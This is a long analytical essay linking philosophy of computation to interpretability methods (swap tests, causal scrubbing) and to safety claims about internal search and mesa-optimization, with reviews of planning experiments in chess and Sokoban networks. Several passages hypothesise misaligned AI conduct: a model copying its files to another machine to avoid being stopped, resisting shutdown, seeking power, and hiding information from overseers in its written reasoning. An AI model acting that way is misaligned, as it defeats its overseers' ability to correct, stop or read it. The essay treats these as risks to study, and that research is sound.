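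Shagrir's objection about the arm seems to apply to content too. If L, M and H mean "no pressure", "light pressure" and "firm pressure", their content picks out neither AND nor OR. Shagrir could say that the device then computes a function with three values, but Piccinini could say the same about the arm with three movements. Shagrir considers this reply in a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), and answers that one could give the arm more than three movements. However, one could also give the states more than three contents.

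In another of Shagrir's examples, M and H both mean "orange", but only H moves the arm. Someone explaining how the device sorts fruit will describe it as an OR gate, and Shagrir takes this to show that content takes priority over movement. But he also allows that the AND gate may explain how the arm moves. The example shows that the choice of automaton depends on what one wants to explain, but not that the device computes OR rather than AND.

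### Egan's deflationary view

Frances Egan gives content an even smaller role, though her theory of computation still uses mathematical functions. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she says that a computational theory describes a causal process by matching physical states with numbers or other mathematical objects. An early stage of vision, for example, takes in light intensities at points in an image and outputs the rate at which intensity changes across it. We can say that the inputs represent intensity values, which Egan calls mathematical content, but this only restates that the mathematics fits the process.

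The more familiar kind of content, as when a neuroscientist says that a state represents an edge, is what she calls a gloss, an informal characterisation that serves some purpose of the theorist. The same state could have had a different content or none, and no special relation ties it to what it represents. When a frog is hunting, one of its internal states correlates with flies, but also with food and with small dark moving things. A scientist may say the state represents any of these, depending on whether they are studying the frog's place in its environment, its survival or the workings of its prey-catching mechanism. The frog succeeds because of the ordinary correlations between its internal states and its normal surroundings.

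In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a comment on the book, Shagrir asks what determines the mathematical function. If the familiar kind of content determines it, and that content is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too, whereas Egan regards computational structures as real. Shagrir's example is a gate whose output is high if either input is high, connected to two pressure sensors and an arm. In one arrangement, a pressed sensor sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so pressing either sensor moves it. In the other, a pressed sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so both sensors have to be pressed. We explain the first arm's behaviour by OR and the second's by AND, although the gate is the same. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent.

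Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference is causal. She argues that once we have specified which voltages reach the gate and how it responds to them, we don't need content to settle anything further. She seems right about this example, because we can describe both arrangements completely in terms of sensors, voltages and movements. So the gate counts as OR or AND only together with its wiring.

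Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies raise a different objection to Egan's view. They argue that neuroscientists have to assign content before they can identify the vehicles of a computation, because they look for signals that correlate with whatever they take the signals to represent, such as the appearance of a cue. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that researchers have to start from such a variable, which might be a feature of the stimulus or of the animal's behaviour. But content can guide the search for a computation without being part of what makes it that computation. In the discussion below her precis, Egan similarly says that scientists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of what an animal knows or sees, but it doesn't follow that their explanation has to use such terms.

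### Kripke on machines

Kripke's 1982 book, the source of the plus and quus puzzle, contains an older argument that a physical machine does not fix a function. Kripke considers a reply to his sceptic in which someone builds a machine that adds and says that "plus" means whatever function the machine computes. If "machine" means a program, the sceptic can reinterpret the program like any other instruction. If it means a physical object, the reply has two problems.

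Physical machines are finite and can break down. An eight-digit calculator accepts no number above 99,999,999, so its behaviour, like a person's dispositions, also fits functions that differ from addition beyond that point. If a gear slips and a machine answers 5 to 68 + 57, we call this a malfunction because we know its designer built it to add. Without the designer, we could equally say that it correctly computed a function whose value for those numbers is 5. The designer's intention does not settle which function the machine computes, because the sceptic's doubts apply to the designer too.

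If we say a machine computes whatever function it would compute with unlimited memory and parts that never failed, we assume we already know which function that is. There are many ways to add memory to a calculator, and to choose one that keeps it adding, we must already have decided that it is an adder. Which changes in its parts count as failures also depends on what we have decided it computes.

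Piccinini's appeal to purposes explains breakdowns better. A heart that stops is failing even though nobody designed it, so a standard of correct working need not come from anyone's intentions. Purposes help less with the problem of finite size, because a circuit's history of use or selection includes only numbers up to some limit. Shagrir's semantic view doesn't avoid the problem either, because it relies on facts about what states mean, which Kripke's sceptic questions.

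### What all sides accept

The philosophers in this debate agree about how the three-voltage device behaves. For example, two inputs between 7 and 10 volts produce an output between 7 and 10 volts. Dewhurst thinks the full pattern of inputs and outputs is the computation, and Shagrir thinks it is what we classify when we say which computation the device performs, but both can describe it without saying what the voltages represent. Shagrir also grants that implementing an automaton is not a semantic matter. So they can all accept that the device is an AND gate if only H counts as 1 and an OR gate if M does too, and that no grouping of neighbouring voltages makes it an XOR gate.

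Whether an input affects the output also doesn't depend on what the voltages represent. If one input is M, the output is M whatever the other input is. In the AND reading, M is 0 and one 0 is enough to make the output 0, while in the OR reading, M is 1 and one 1 is enough to make the output 1. The other input would still have no effect if the voltages represented nothing.

Someone still has to choose to describe the device in volts, treat 7 to 10 as a single range and ignore temperature. These choices reflect what people want to know, but they don't determine what any state of the device represents. Kripke's two problems do limit what the table can establish. It covers only inputs the device can take while intact, and it gives no standard for deciding whether a different output, after a wire has melted, would be a mistake.

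## Whether a trained network runs one algorithm

A trained network's weights determine its arithmetic, but safety claims usually describe an algorithm. Claims such as "this model searches over plans" and "this answer came from the usual mechanism" summarize billions of multiplications and additions as a few steps. Shagrir's gate could count as AND or OR depending on how one grouped three voltage ranges, and a layer with thousands of activations allows far more groupings. Researchers can read and change any of a network's internal states, which they can't do with a brain, so they have tried to determine by experiment which algorithm a network runs.

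### Swapping activations between runs

The main test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones, and proposes a map from the network's activations to those variables. The researcher then changes a variable partway through the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network, and checks whether both give the same output.

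Suppose an algorithm for two-digit addition has a variable for the carried one. The carry is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29. If we run the algorithm on the first sum but substitute the carry from the second, the answer drops to 81. To test a network, a researcher runs it on both sums, copies the activations thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the network runs this algorithm, it should output 81. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

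A trained network rarely keeps a variable in neurons of its own. Researchers therefore apply a one-to-one map φ to a layer's activations h, which gives a new list z of the same length, and assign some entries of z to the variable. They make the swap in z and convert back:

z = φ(h) → replace the variable's entries to get z\* → h\* = φ⁻¹(z\*)

The network then continues from h\*. Distributed alignment search, a common method, uses a rotation for φ and trains it until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

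Causal scrubbing is a related test. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour. For example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that if a component only detects whether the input is even, replacing its activation with one from a different even input should leave the output unchanged. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows that the test can pass a false hypothesis when the replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others, so that average performance stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction.

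### One network, two algorithms

Even the stricter test does not single out one algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task from psychology that uses two pairs of symbols. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, so AA BB and AB CD get a yes, and AA BC gets a no. A slightly simplified version of their example compares two algorithms for this task:

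- Pairwise: work out whether the first pair matches (r₁) and whether the second pair matches (r₂), then answer yes if r₁ = r₂.
- Direct: work out the answer from all four symbols in one step. Work out r₁ as well, but never use it.

Suppose the middle layer of a network holds two numbers, p and q. On every input, p equals r₁ and q is the right answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). The network outputs q. The direct algorithm passes the swap test if we read p as r₁ and q as the answer, because replacing p with its value from another run never changes the output, and replacing q always produces the other run's answer.

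The pairwise algorithm passes too, under a different map:

r₁ = p  
r₂ = 1 if p = q, and 0 otherwise

On the input AA BC, r₁ is 1, r₂ is 0 and the answer is no, so p = 1 and q = 0. If r₁ is replaced with 0, its value in a run on AB CC, the pairwise algorithm has r₁ = r₂ = 0 and outputs yes. These values correspond to p = 0 and q = 1, so the network also outputs yes. This works for every pair of inputs because converting r₁ and r₂ back into q requires checking whether they are equal, which means the map, not the network, performs the last step of the pairwise algorithm.

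The two algorithms differ on whether the network uses its comparison of the first pair. Both maps read r₁ from p, but changing "only r₁" means holding q fixed in one case and r₂ fixed in the other. Geiger and his co-authors expect many people to feel that such a network does not really run the pairwise algorithm. They attribute that feeling to ideas about what makes a good explanation, since the swaps themselves give perfect control.

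### Unrestricted maps

A sufficiently flexible map can do all of an algorithm's work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any one-to-one function, a network passes the swap test for every algorithm that solves the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
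- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable one of its own and leave a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

In outline, the second assumption means that the activations still identify the input, so the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm from them. The paper proves that this assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. After a swap, the map has to return activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The fourth assumption excludes algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers.

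Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the theorem did not. On the task with two pairs, they tested a small trained network for the pairwise algorithm. With rotations, swap accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, but with flexible non-linear maps it was close to perfect at every layer. With such maps, swap accuracy was also over 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

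A more realistic test used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". The candidate algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent swap accuracy on models with random weights. One model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map made the algorithm fit almost perfectly from the start. A network that has learned nothing cannot be running the algorithm in any useful sense, so the fit must have come from the map.

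### Counting the explanations of one small network

Much simpler maps also leave many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search its parts exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by deciding which of its activations count as 1 and which as 0. A neuron, like Shagrir's gate, can have more than one reading, and each choice affects how the next neuron can be read. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each, not counting those that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1.

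They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that passed the swap test. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

Further experiments used networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

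The count of 45,543 probably overstates the problem. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself need not be the one the whole network uses, because the network may contain several parts that could each compute it. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since they passed tests that made swaps in the whole network. Nobody can exhaustively search a large model, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

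### Putnam's rock

Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B and A in three minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so in those three minutes it goes through three different states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. If "A" means "s₁ or s₃" and "B" means "s₂", the rock has also gone through A, B and A. The same method works for any other sequence.

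In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that matching one history is not enough to implement an automaton. An automaton's rules also determine what it would have done from other states, and a system that implements it must support the same counterfactuals. Putnam's grouping leaves out every state the rock was never in. Chalmers also favoured automata whose states have several components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system.

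Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defended a weaker result than Putnam's, that any open system can match the steps an automaton takes on one input over a limited time. This may matter to someone who thinks running a program is enough for having a mind. It does not help with safety claims, which concern inputs the model has not yet received.

The swap test already includes Chalmers's requirement, because each swap checks what the network would have done if a variable had taken another value. As Geiger and his co-authors point out, the theorem about unrestricted maps is therefore a stronger triviality result than Putnam's. It is also narrower, since it covers only networks that already solve the task, while Putnam's result applies even to a rock. Unlike Putnam's interpretations, the many interpretations of the XOR network need only simple groupings of states.

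Geiger and his co-authors accept the theorem's conclusion. They argue that a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and that if this class is unrestricted, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. They add that many of these claims of implementation are true but explain little.

### Restricting the maps

Most researchers permit only linear maps, usually rotations. Each layer of a network starts by multiplying its input by a table of weights, so later layers can easily use what a linear map extracts. This restriction excludes the pairwise algorithm from the two-number example. Suppose we swap r₁ from a run with p = 0 and q = 1 into one with p = 1 and q = 1, and separately from a run with p = 0 and q = 0 into one with p = 1 and q = 0. In both cases the two runs differ only in p and by the same amount, so under a linear map both swaps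 must change q by the same amount. But under the pairwise algorithm, q must fall in the first case and rise in the second.

There is some evidence that linear maps track what a network has learned. In the experiments with names, their swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's success at the task. Sutter and colleagues took this as a reason to favour linear maps but could not justify the choice formally. But networks can store information nonlinearly, as in the small recurrent networks that Geiger and colleagues cite.

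Linear maps can also give false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no connection to later layers. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can tie the two together, so that swapping in the gender from another sentence changes "is" to "are" and the model passes the test for a grammar rule it does not use.

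Researchers trained a map with this effect on a real language model, without adding a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, is a less obvious case. Rotations had failed to locate the carry in it, but a slightly more flexible linear map passed the swap test. Removing the two dimensions that this map relied on lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, though other parts of the model may have compensated. The researchers could also train maps of this kind so that swapping the carry changed the answer by some amount other than 10, which makes it doubtful that the original map had found the model's method of addition.

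Removing dimensions tests whether the network uses something, whereas a swap shows only that one can control the network through it. Sometimes the weights alone show whether the network uses it. In the two-number example, the weight from p to the output is zero, so the network cannot be using p at that point. Exact zeros are rare in ordinary networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, but even their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

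Simplicity favours the direct algorithm in the example, since its map only has to read off p and q. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a candidate. There is also no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter, Minder and their co-authors tested a map on sentences with names it had not been trained on, swap accuracy was low. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model that depends on only the first of two inputs. An abstraction that attributes the output to the second input passes as long as the two are always equal, but makes a wrong prediction once they differ. Geiger and his co-authors think people mostly want explanations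 to predict new cases. But no new input can distinguish the pairwise algorithm from the direct one, because both give the same output on every input and pass every swap.

### Claims that an algorithm is absent

Safety claims about algorithms are often negative. Let K be a kind of algorithm, such as search over long-term outcomes, and let C be the class of permitted maps. The claim that K is absent then becomes:

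for every algorithm A in K and every map φ in C, the network fails the swap test for A under φ

The claim is harder to satisfy the more maps C contains. If C contains every one-to-one map, the claim is false for almost any network with enough room. This is because a search can compute any function f by listing the possible outputs, scoring the one that equals f(x) as 1 and the others as 0, and choosing the output with the highest score. A network that computes f passes the test for this search under some map, even if it never compares any outputs.

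If C contains only maps that assign whole neurons to variables, the claim is much easier to satisfy, but it may miss what the developer is looking for. In earlier work on the task with two pairs, Geiger and others could not find the pairwise algorithm in a trained network by looking at sets of neurons, but they found it after a rotation.

Failing to find a map also does not prove that C contains none. Sutter, Minder and their co-authors also tested an algorithm that copies the first symbol into a variable. Swap accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with non-linear maps, but further experiments suggested that the maps were too small and the information was there.

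A developer who names K, C and the range of inputs has at least made a claim that someone could refute by producing a map. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports growing calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims of this sort. The bridge premise must then also justify the choice of C, because a network that searched using non-linear representations could satisfy the claim for linear maps and its outputs could be just as harmful.

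## The claim that a model does not search over long-term outcomes

A developer who claims that a model does not search over long-term outcomes has to say what would count as such a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the definition that AI alignment work usually starts from. It calls a system an optimizer if the system looks through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by a standard explicitly represented inside it. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

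### Candidates, scores and selection

An optimizer in this sense generates a set of candidates C, computes a score s(a) for each candidate a, and selects the one with the highest score:

a\* = the a in C for which s(a) is highest

A real search may examine only some of the candidates and settle for a good one. The definition can drop the word "represented", which brings in content, and require only that the network computes a number for each candidate and that these numbers determine which candidate it uses. A developer can deny that a model does this without saying what earns a high score, so the denial attributes no goal to the model. Biologists tend to use "search" differently. *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* holds that an animal starts searching only when it begins to seek a goal, meaning the function for which natural selection adapted the behaviour.

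Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to distinguish optimizers from things that are merely well designed. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't compare alternatives, as its designer did. In a later AXRP interview about the paper, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on a system's internal workings. A network that searches and one that relies on many rules of thumb can behave identically in training, but he expects them to behave differently in new situations.

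The definition is still loose, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise one. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski arranges methods on a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the range where an answer could lie, still goes through possibilities, whereas calculus can find the top of a curve directly. The 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. In the comments, John Wentworth defends a broader definition, in which search is any general method that takes an objective and returns something that scores well on it. The post's author objects that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying out any solutions. A developer therefore has to choose how many candidates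 a process must evaluate to count as search, such as two, and defend that choice.

### What "long-term" and "over outcomes" add

Search by itself is common and usually harmless. *An oversight in risks from learned optimization* gives the example of simulated annealing, a search method that scientists use to predict protein structures. A language model could run a similar search as one step in processing a sentence, perhaps to choose between two readings of an ambiguous word, without forming any plan for the world.

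"Over outcomes" limits the claim to searches that score a candidate by what would follow from it. Suppose part of the network, m, takes a state x and an action a and returns a next state. Another part, V, turns a state into a number. The network can then score a plan of H actions by simulating it:

x₁ = m(x₀, a₁), x₂ = m(x₁, a₂), and so on up to x_H  
s(a₁, …, a_H) = V(x_H)

"Long-term" could mean that H, the number of simulated steps, exceeds some threshold. Counting steps does not require interpreting what the states represent. The architecture also bounds H. If each simulated step takes at least one layer, a network with 50 layers can simulate at most 50 steps in a row before it produces a token.

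However, a step has no fixed length. "Move the knight" covers a few seconds and "found a company" covers years, so converting steps into time requires saying what they stand for. V can also reflect outcomes many steps ahead. Some game-playing networks compute a number for each available action, trained to approximate the total reward that follows, and take the action with the highest number. A limit on H would not exclude these networks because they simulate nothing, even though the numbers they compute reflect rewards in the distant future.

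The word "outcomes" is easier to define without referring to what the network's states represent. Calling x₁ a predicted state describes what it represents, but a researcher could instead compare x₁ with the activations that the network forms after the action has happened. If the two regularly match, m forecasts the network's own later activations, which is a fact about two lists of numbers. This test would miss a network that uses one format for imagined situations and another for real ones. It also would not distinguish a search over chess positions from a search over ways to take control of a company. To tell those apart, the developer needs to know either what the states represent or what the model's outputs are connected to.

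### Thermostats, tables and chess engines

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on whenever the room is colder than that. It has a target temperature, but it does not search, because it never compares alternative actions. Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls this control. A control process takes a single path and corrects it along the way, whereas a selection process can try many options before it outputs one. Demski classifies guided missiles as mostly control too. A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from formulas, without comparing different courses.

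Suppose someone runs a chess engine on every possible position and stores its moves in a table. A program that looks up its moves in the table plays exactly as the engine does. If it finds the current position by going down the list until an entry matches, it does search in a limited sense, with the entries as candidates and the match as the score. But it searches over stored positions, not outcomes, and it never compares moves. Nobody could build the full table, because chess has far too many positions. The example shows only that two systems can make the same moves in every game even if only one of them searches over outcomes.

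The engine itself may use minimax, which is the clearest case of search. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine scores the positions after A as 3 and 9, and those after B as 5 and 6, where higher is better for White. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 5, and the engine plays B. The moves are the candidates, their worst-case values are the scores, and H is 2. With a larger H, the engine searches over fairly distant outcomes, but this is harmless as long as the outcomes are chess positions.

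A network that learns to imitate a chess engine is similar to the table but more realistic. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) credits them with grandmaster-level play without search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this kind of system amortised because the computation spent finding good answers during training is reused many times later. A direct optimizer works out each answer afresh. An amortised network does not search if it goes straight from the position to a move. But the best way to imitate a search might be to carry one out, and Conjecture accepts that training could produce a direct optimizer inside an amortised one. "Without search" in the chess results means that no search program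 surrounds the network, so experiments are needed to determine whether the network searches internally.

The definition is least useful for a language model that writes out three plans, estimates the results of each and then picks one. Each pass through the network produces one token and need not contain a search, but the system as a whole generates candidates, scores them and selects one. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists such written reasoning among methods of search, alongside best-of-N, in which a program samples N answers and keeps the one that scores highest. The model might also call a route planner, which would run the search in ordinary software. "No search inside one pass" could be true of all these systems and give almost no information about what they will do. A useful claim has to cover the network, its written reasoning and its tools together. People can at least read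 the reasoning, though Conjecture warns that a model could hide information in the tokens for later passes to use.

### An argument from the absence of search

The case for safety would run as follows:

1. Harmful long-term planning requires a search over long-term outcomes.
2. This model runs no such search.
3. Therefore this model does no harmful long-term planning.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If "planning" means searching over long-term outcomes, the first premise is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't rule out a model that causes the same harm in another way. To support a claim about safety, the first premise must mean that a model that uses rules of thumb instead of search could not steer events towards a distant harmful result.

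### Harm from rules of thumb

Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a system that does not search is as concerning as an equally effective one that does. Learned rules can also favour gaining resources or avoiding interruption, because those steps help with many tasks. Suppose training often interrupts a model's work and the model scores better when it has saved copies elsewhere. It could learn the rule "when someone is about to stop the program, copy the files to another machine" without comparing possible futures.

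Matthew Barnett gives an example in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A simulated spacecraft learns to land on a pad between two flags, and during training the pad is always red. The spacecraft learns to fire its thrusters so that it drifts towards red ground. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, it flies competently to the crater. It does this by following a few rules, without any search. Barnett adds that a more capable agent could have the same structure and use search as a tool, for instance to find the fastest route to Paris. The fault would still lie in the rules that determine when the agent searches.

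Hubinger replied that simple examples like the lander are easy to produce, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seemed to need optimization. He was quite uncertain about this. In their 2019 paper, he and his colleagues had already said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent and unsafe objective.

Conjecture gives a better reason to think that search matters. Given only the rules and a great deal of computation, a chess program that searches can find moves unlike any it has made before. An amortised player has to see millions of games, and its play tends to stay close to them. Demski also suggests that if a model has no single objective behind its rules, one bad rule gives little reason to expect others that push in the same direction, so its mistakes may not form a plan.

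These replies make the premise plausible for harm that would require devising a new strategy in a situation unlike the training data. They support it much less for familiar kinds of harm, such as fraud, blackmail and sabotage. People have written about these at length, and a model trained on that text could carry out a long scheme by doing what usually comes next at each stage.

### Ruling search out

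The second premise would be easier to defend if training had no tendency to produce search. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to argue that it does have one in varied environments. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It spends f(x) bits on making a network that can contribute x bits of its own in any situation, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

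(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) = 10x², for example, and P is large enough, this total is greatest when x = N/20, so with ten times as many situations, the best amount of search inside the network would be ten times as large.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training tends not to favor search inside a network, because the network can use only a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, perhaps 50 steps in a row. Search uses up steps that better rules of thumb could have used. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as random mazes. Its argument is reasonable for a single pass, but written reasoning gives a model many more steps. A particular model may also contain search even if search is unlikely in general.

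In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski says that nobody knows how to rule out mesa-optimizers, and considers two natural attempts. Favouring networks with short descriptions may not exclude planners. A network that predicts what people write already has to model people who plan, so planning may add little or nothing to its description. Favouring small circuits may not exclude search either, because a lookup table grows exponentially with the length of its input, and the smallest circuit for a hard task is therefore likely to be a clever algorithm. Stricter limits on running time might only delay trouble, since a system that controls traffic for years could spread a harmful calculation over the whole period.

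Demski advises replacing "internal search" with a more exact concept that covers at least everything dangerous, even if it also covers harmless systems. A cap on computation at each step is one candidate, though Demski doubts that it would cover everything. Inspecting the trained network avoids having to predict what training will produce, and the tools for inspection have improved since 2021. But failing to find a search is only weak evidence that there is none, unless the tools would have found one if it were there.

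### Systems that have to plan

A model with no search at all would also be less useful. Search handles new situations well because it works out an answer for each one, and customers will want systems that can manage a project for months. Developers could instead forbid only searches over long-term outcomes in the world. Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to think that models limited in this way could still be useful. He holds that safe systems need no long-term consequentialist motivations, meaning that they need not value distant results for their own sake, but that they do need to follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown. He thinks systems motivated only by near-term results could still do valuable work, including monitoring other models and helping with alignment research.

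Carlsmith's view is about motivations, but part of it corresponds to a claim about mechanisms. A system could reject a candidate action a using a test r(a) that does not take a simulated future as input. An agent with such a test for lying would refuse to lie now even if refusing led it to tell five lies later. A researcher could try to confirm that r does not depend on the simulated future, but whether r correctly identifies lies is a question about content.

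Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AI systems to pursue results years away when instructed to. The claim that no long-term search occurs is false for those systems, and their safety depends on tests like r. He takes seriously the worry that a capable search will find a harmful plan that the tests don't cover, such as a way to gain power without telling any lies. The danger grows with the number of such routes, so he also wants developers to limit what the system can do.

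## Experiments that looked for planning inside networks

Since 2024, researchers have reported evidence of planning inside networks that play chess, solve puzzles and write rhymes. Most of these experiments looked for a state inside the network that corresponds to a later move or word and affects what the network does now. This is a broader category than internal search, because a network could have such a state without comparing alternatives. Only some of the results are therefore direct evidence against a claim that a model does not search.

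### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines its network with a search program, but they used the network alone, which chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers. The engine's developers had trained the network to match the results of searches run with an earlier network, so it might have learned to carry out a search itself.

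The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, but its last step scores a move using only the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store future moves on those squares too. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning line that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

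For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, doing this on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged a reduction of only 0.55. A probe also identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights.

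The experiment followed one line of play per puzzle, so it did not test whether the network compares several. It also left out puzzles the network gets wrong, because it depended on knowing the correct line. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the algorithm behind the look-ahead. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term and interprets their evidence differently.

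*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes became less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than on a random network. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. We would expect this from a network that compares the two lines, so the result is closer to search than the 2024 one. Here too, the researcher had to specify the lines and squares beforehand. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Finding a separate score for each line inside the network would help distinguish them, but the experiments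 did not isolate one.

A network can contain clear look-ahead that does not determine, or show in, the move it plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its middle layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. The tests from 2024 gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The later layers had shifted towards safer moves, and when the researchers pushed the activations against that shift, the network played the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

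### Planned routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a simulator to plan with. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

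The researchers first chose two properties of a square that a plan might use: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each property can be up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could determine the correct values only after the network had finished a level, by looking back at what it had done.

They then trained linear probes to predict these values from the 32 numbers g at a square. A probe has a list of weights w_k for each value k and predicts the value with the highest w_k·g. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. They also made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The predictions became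 more accurate over those updates, so the network seemed to be improving its routes before it moved.

To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers changed them by adding a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. Changing the player's route made the network solve the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Changing a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent. Random probes of the same strength succeeded about 30 per cent of the time for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for boxes.

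These results are good evidence that the network acts on its stored routes. The evidence about how it finds those routes is weaker, because it came mostly from looking at pictures of the arrows. Bush and colleagues thought the process resembled a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

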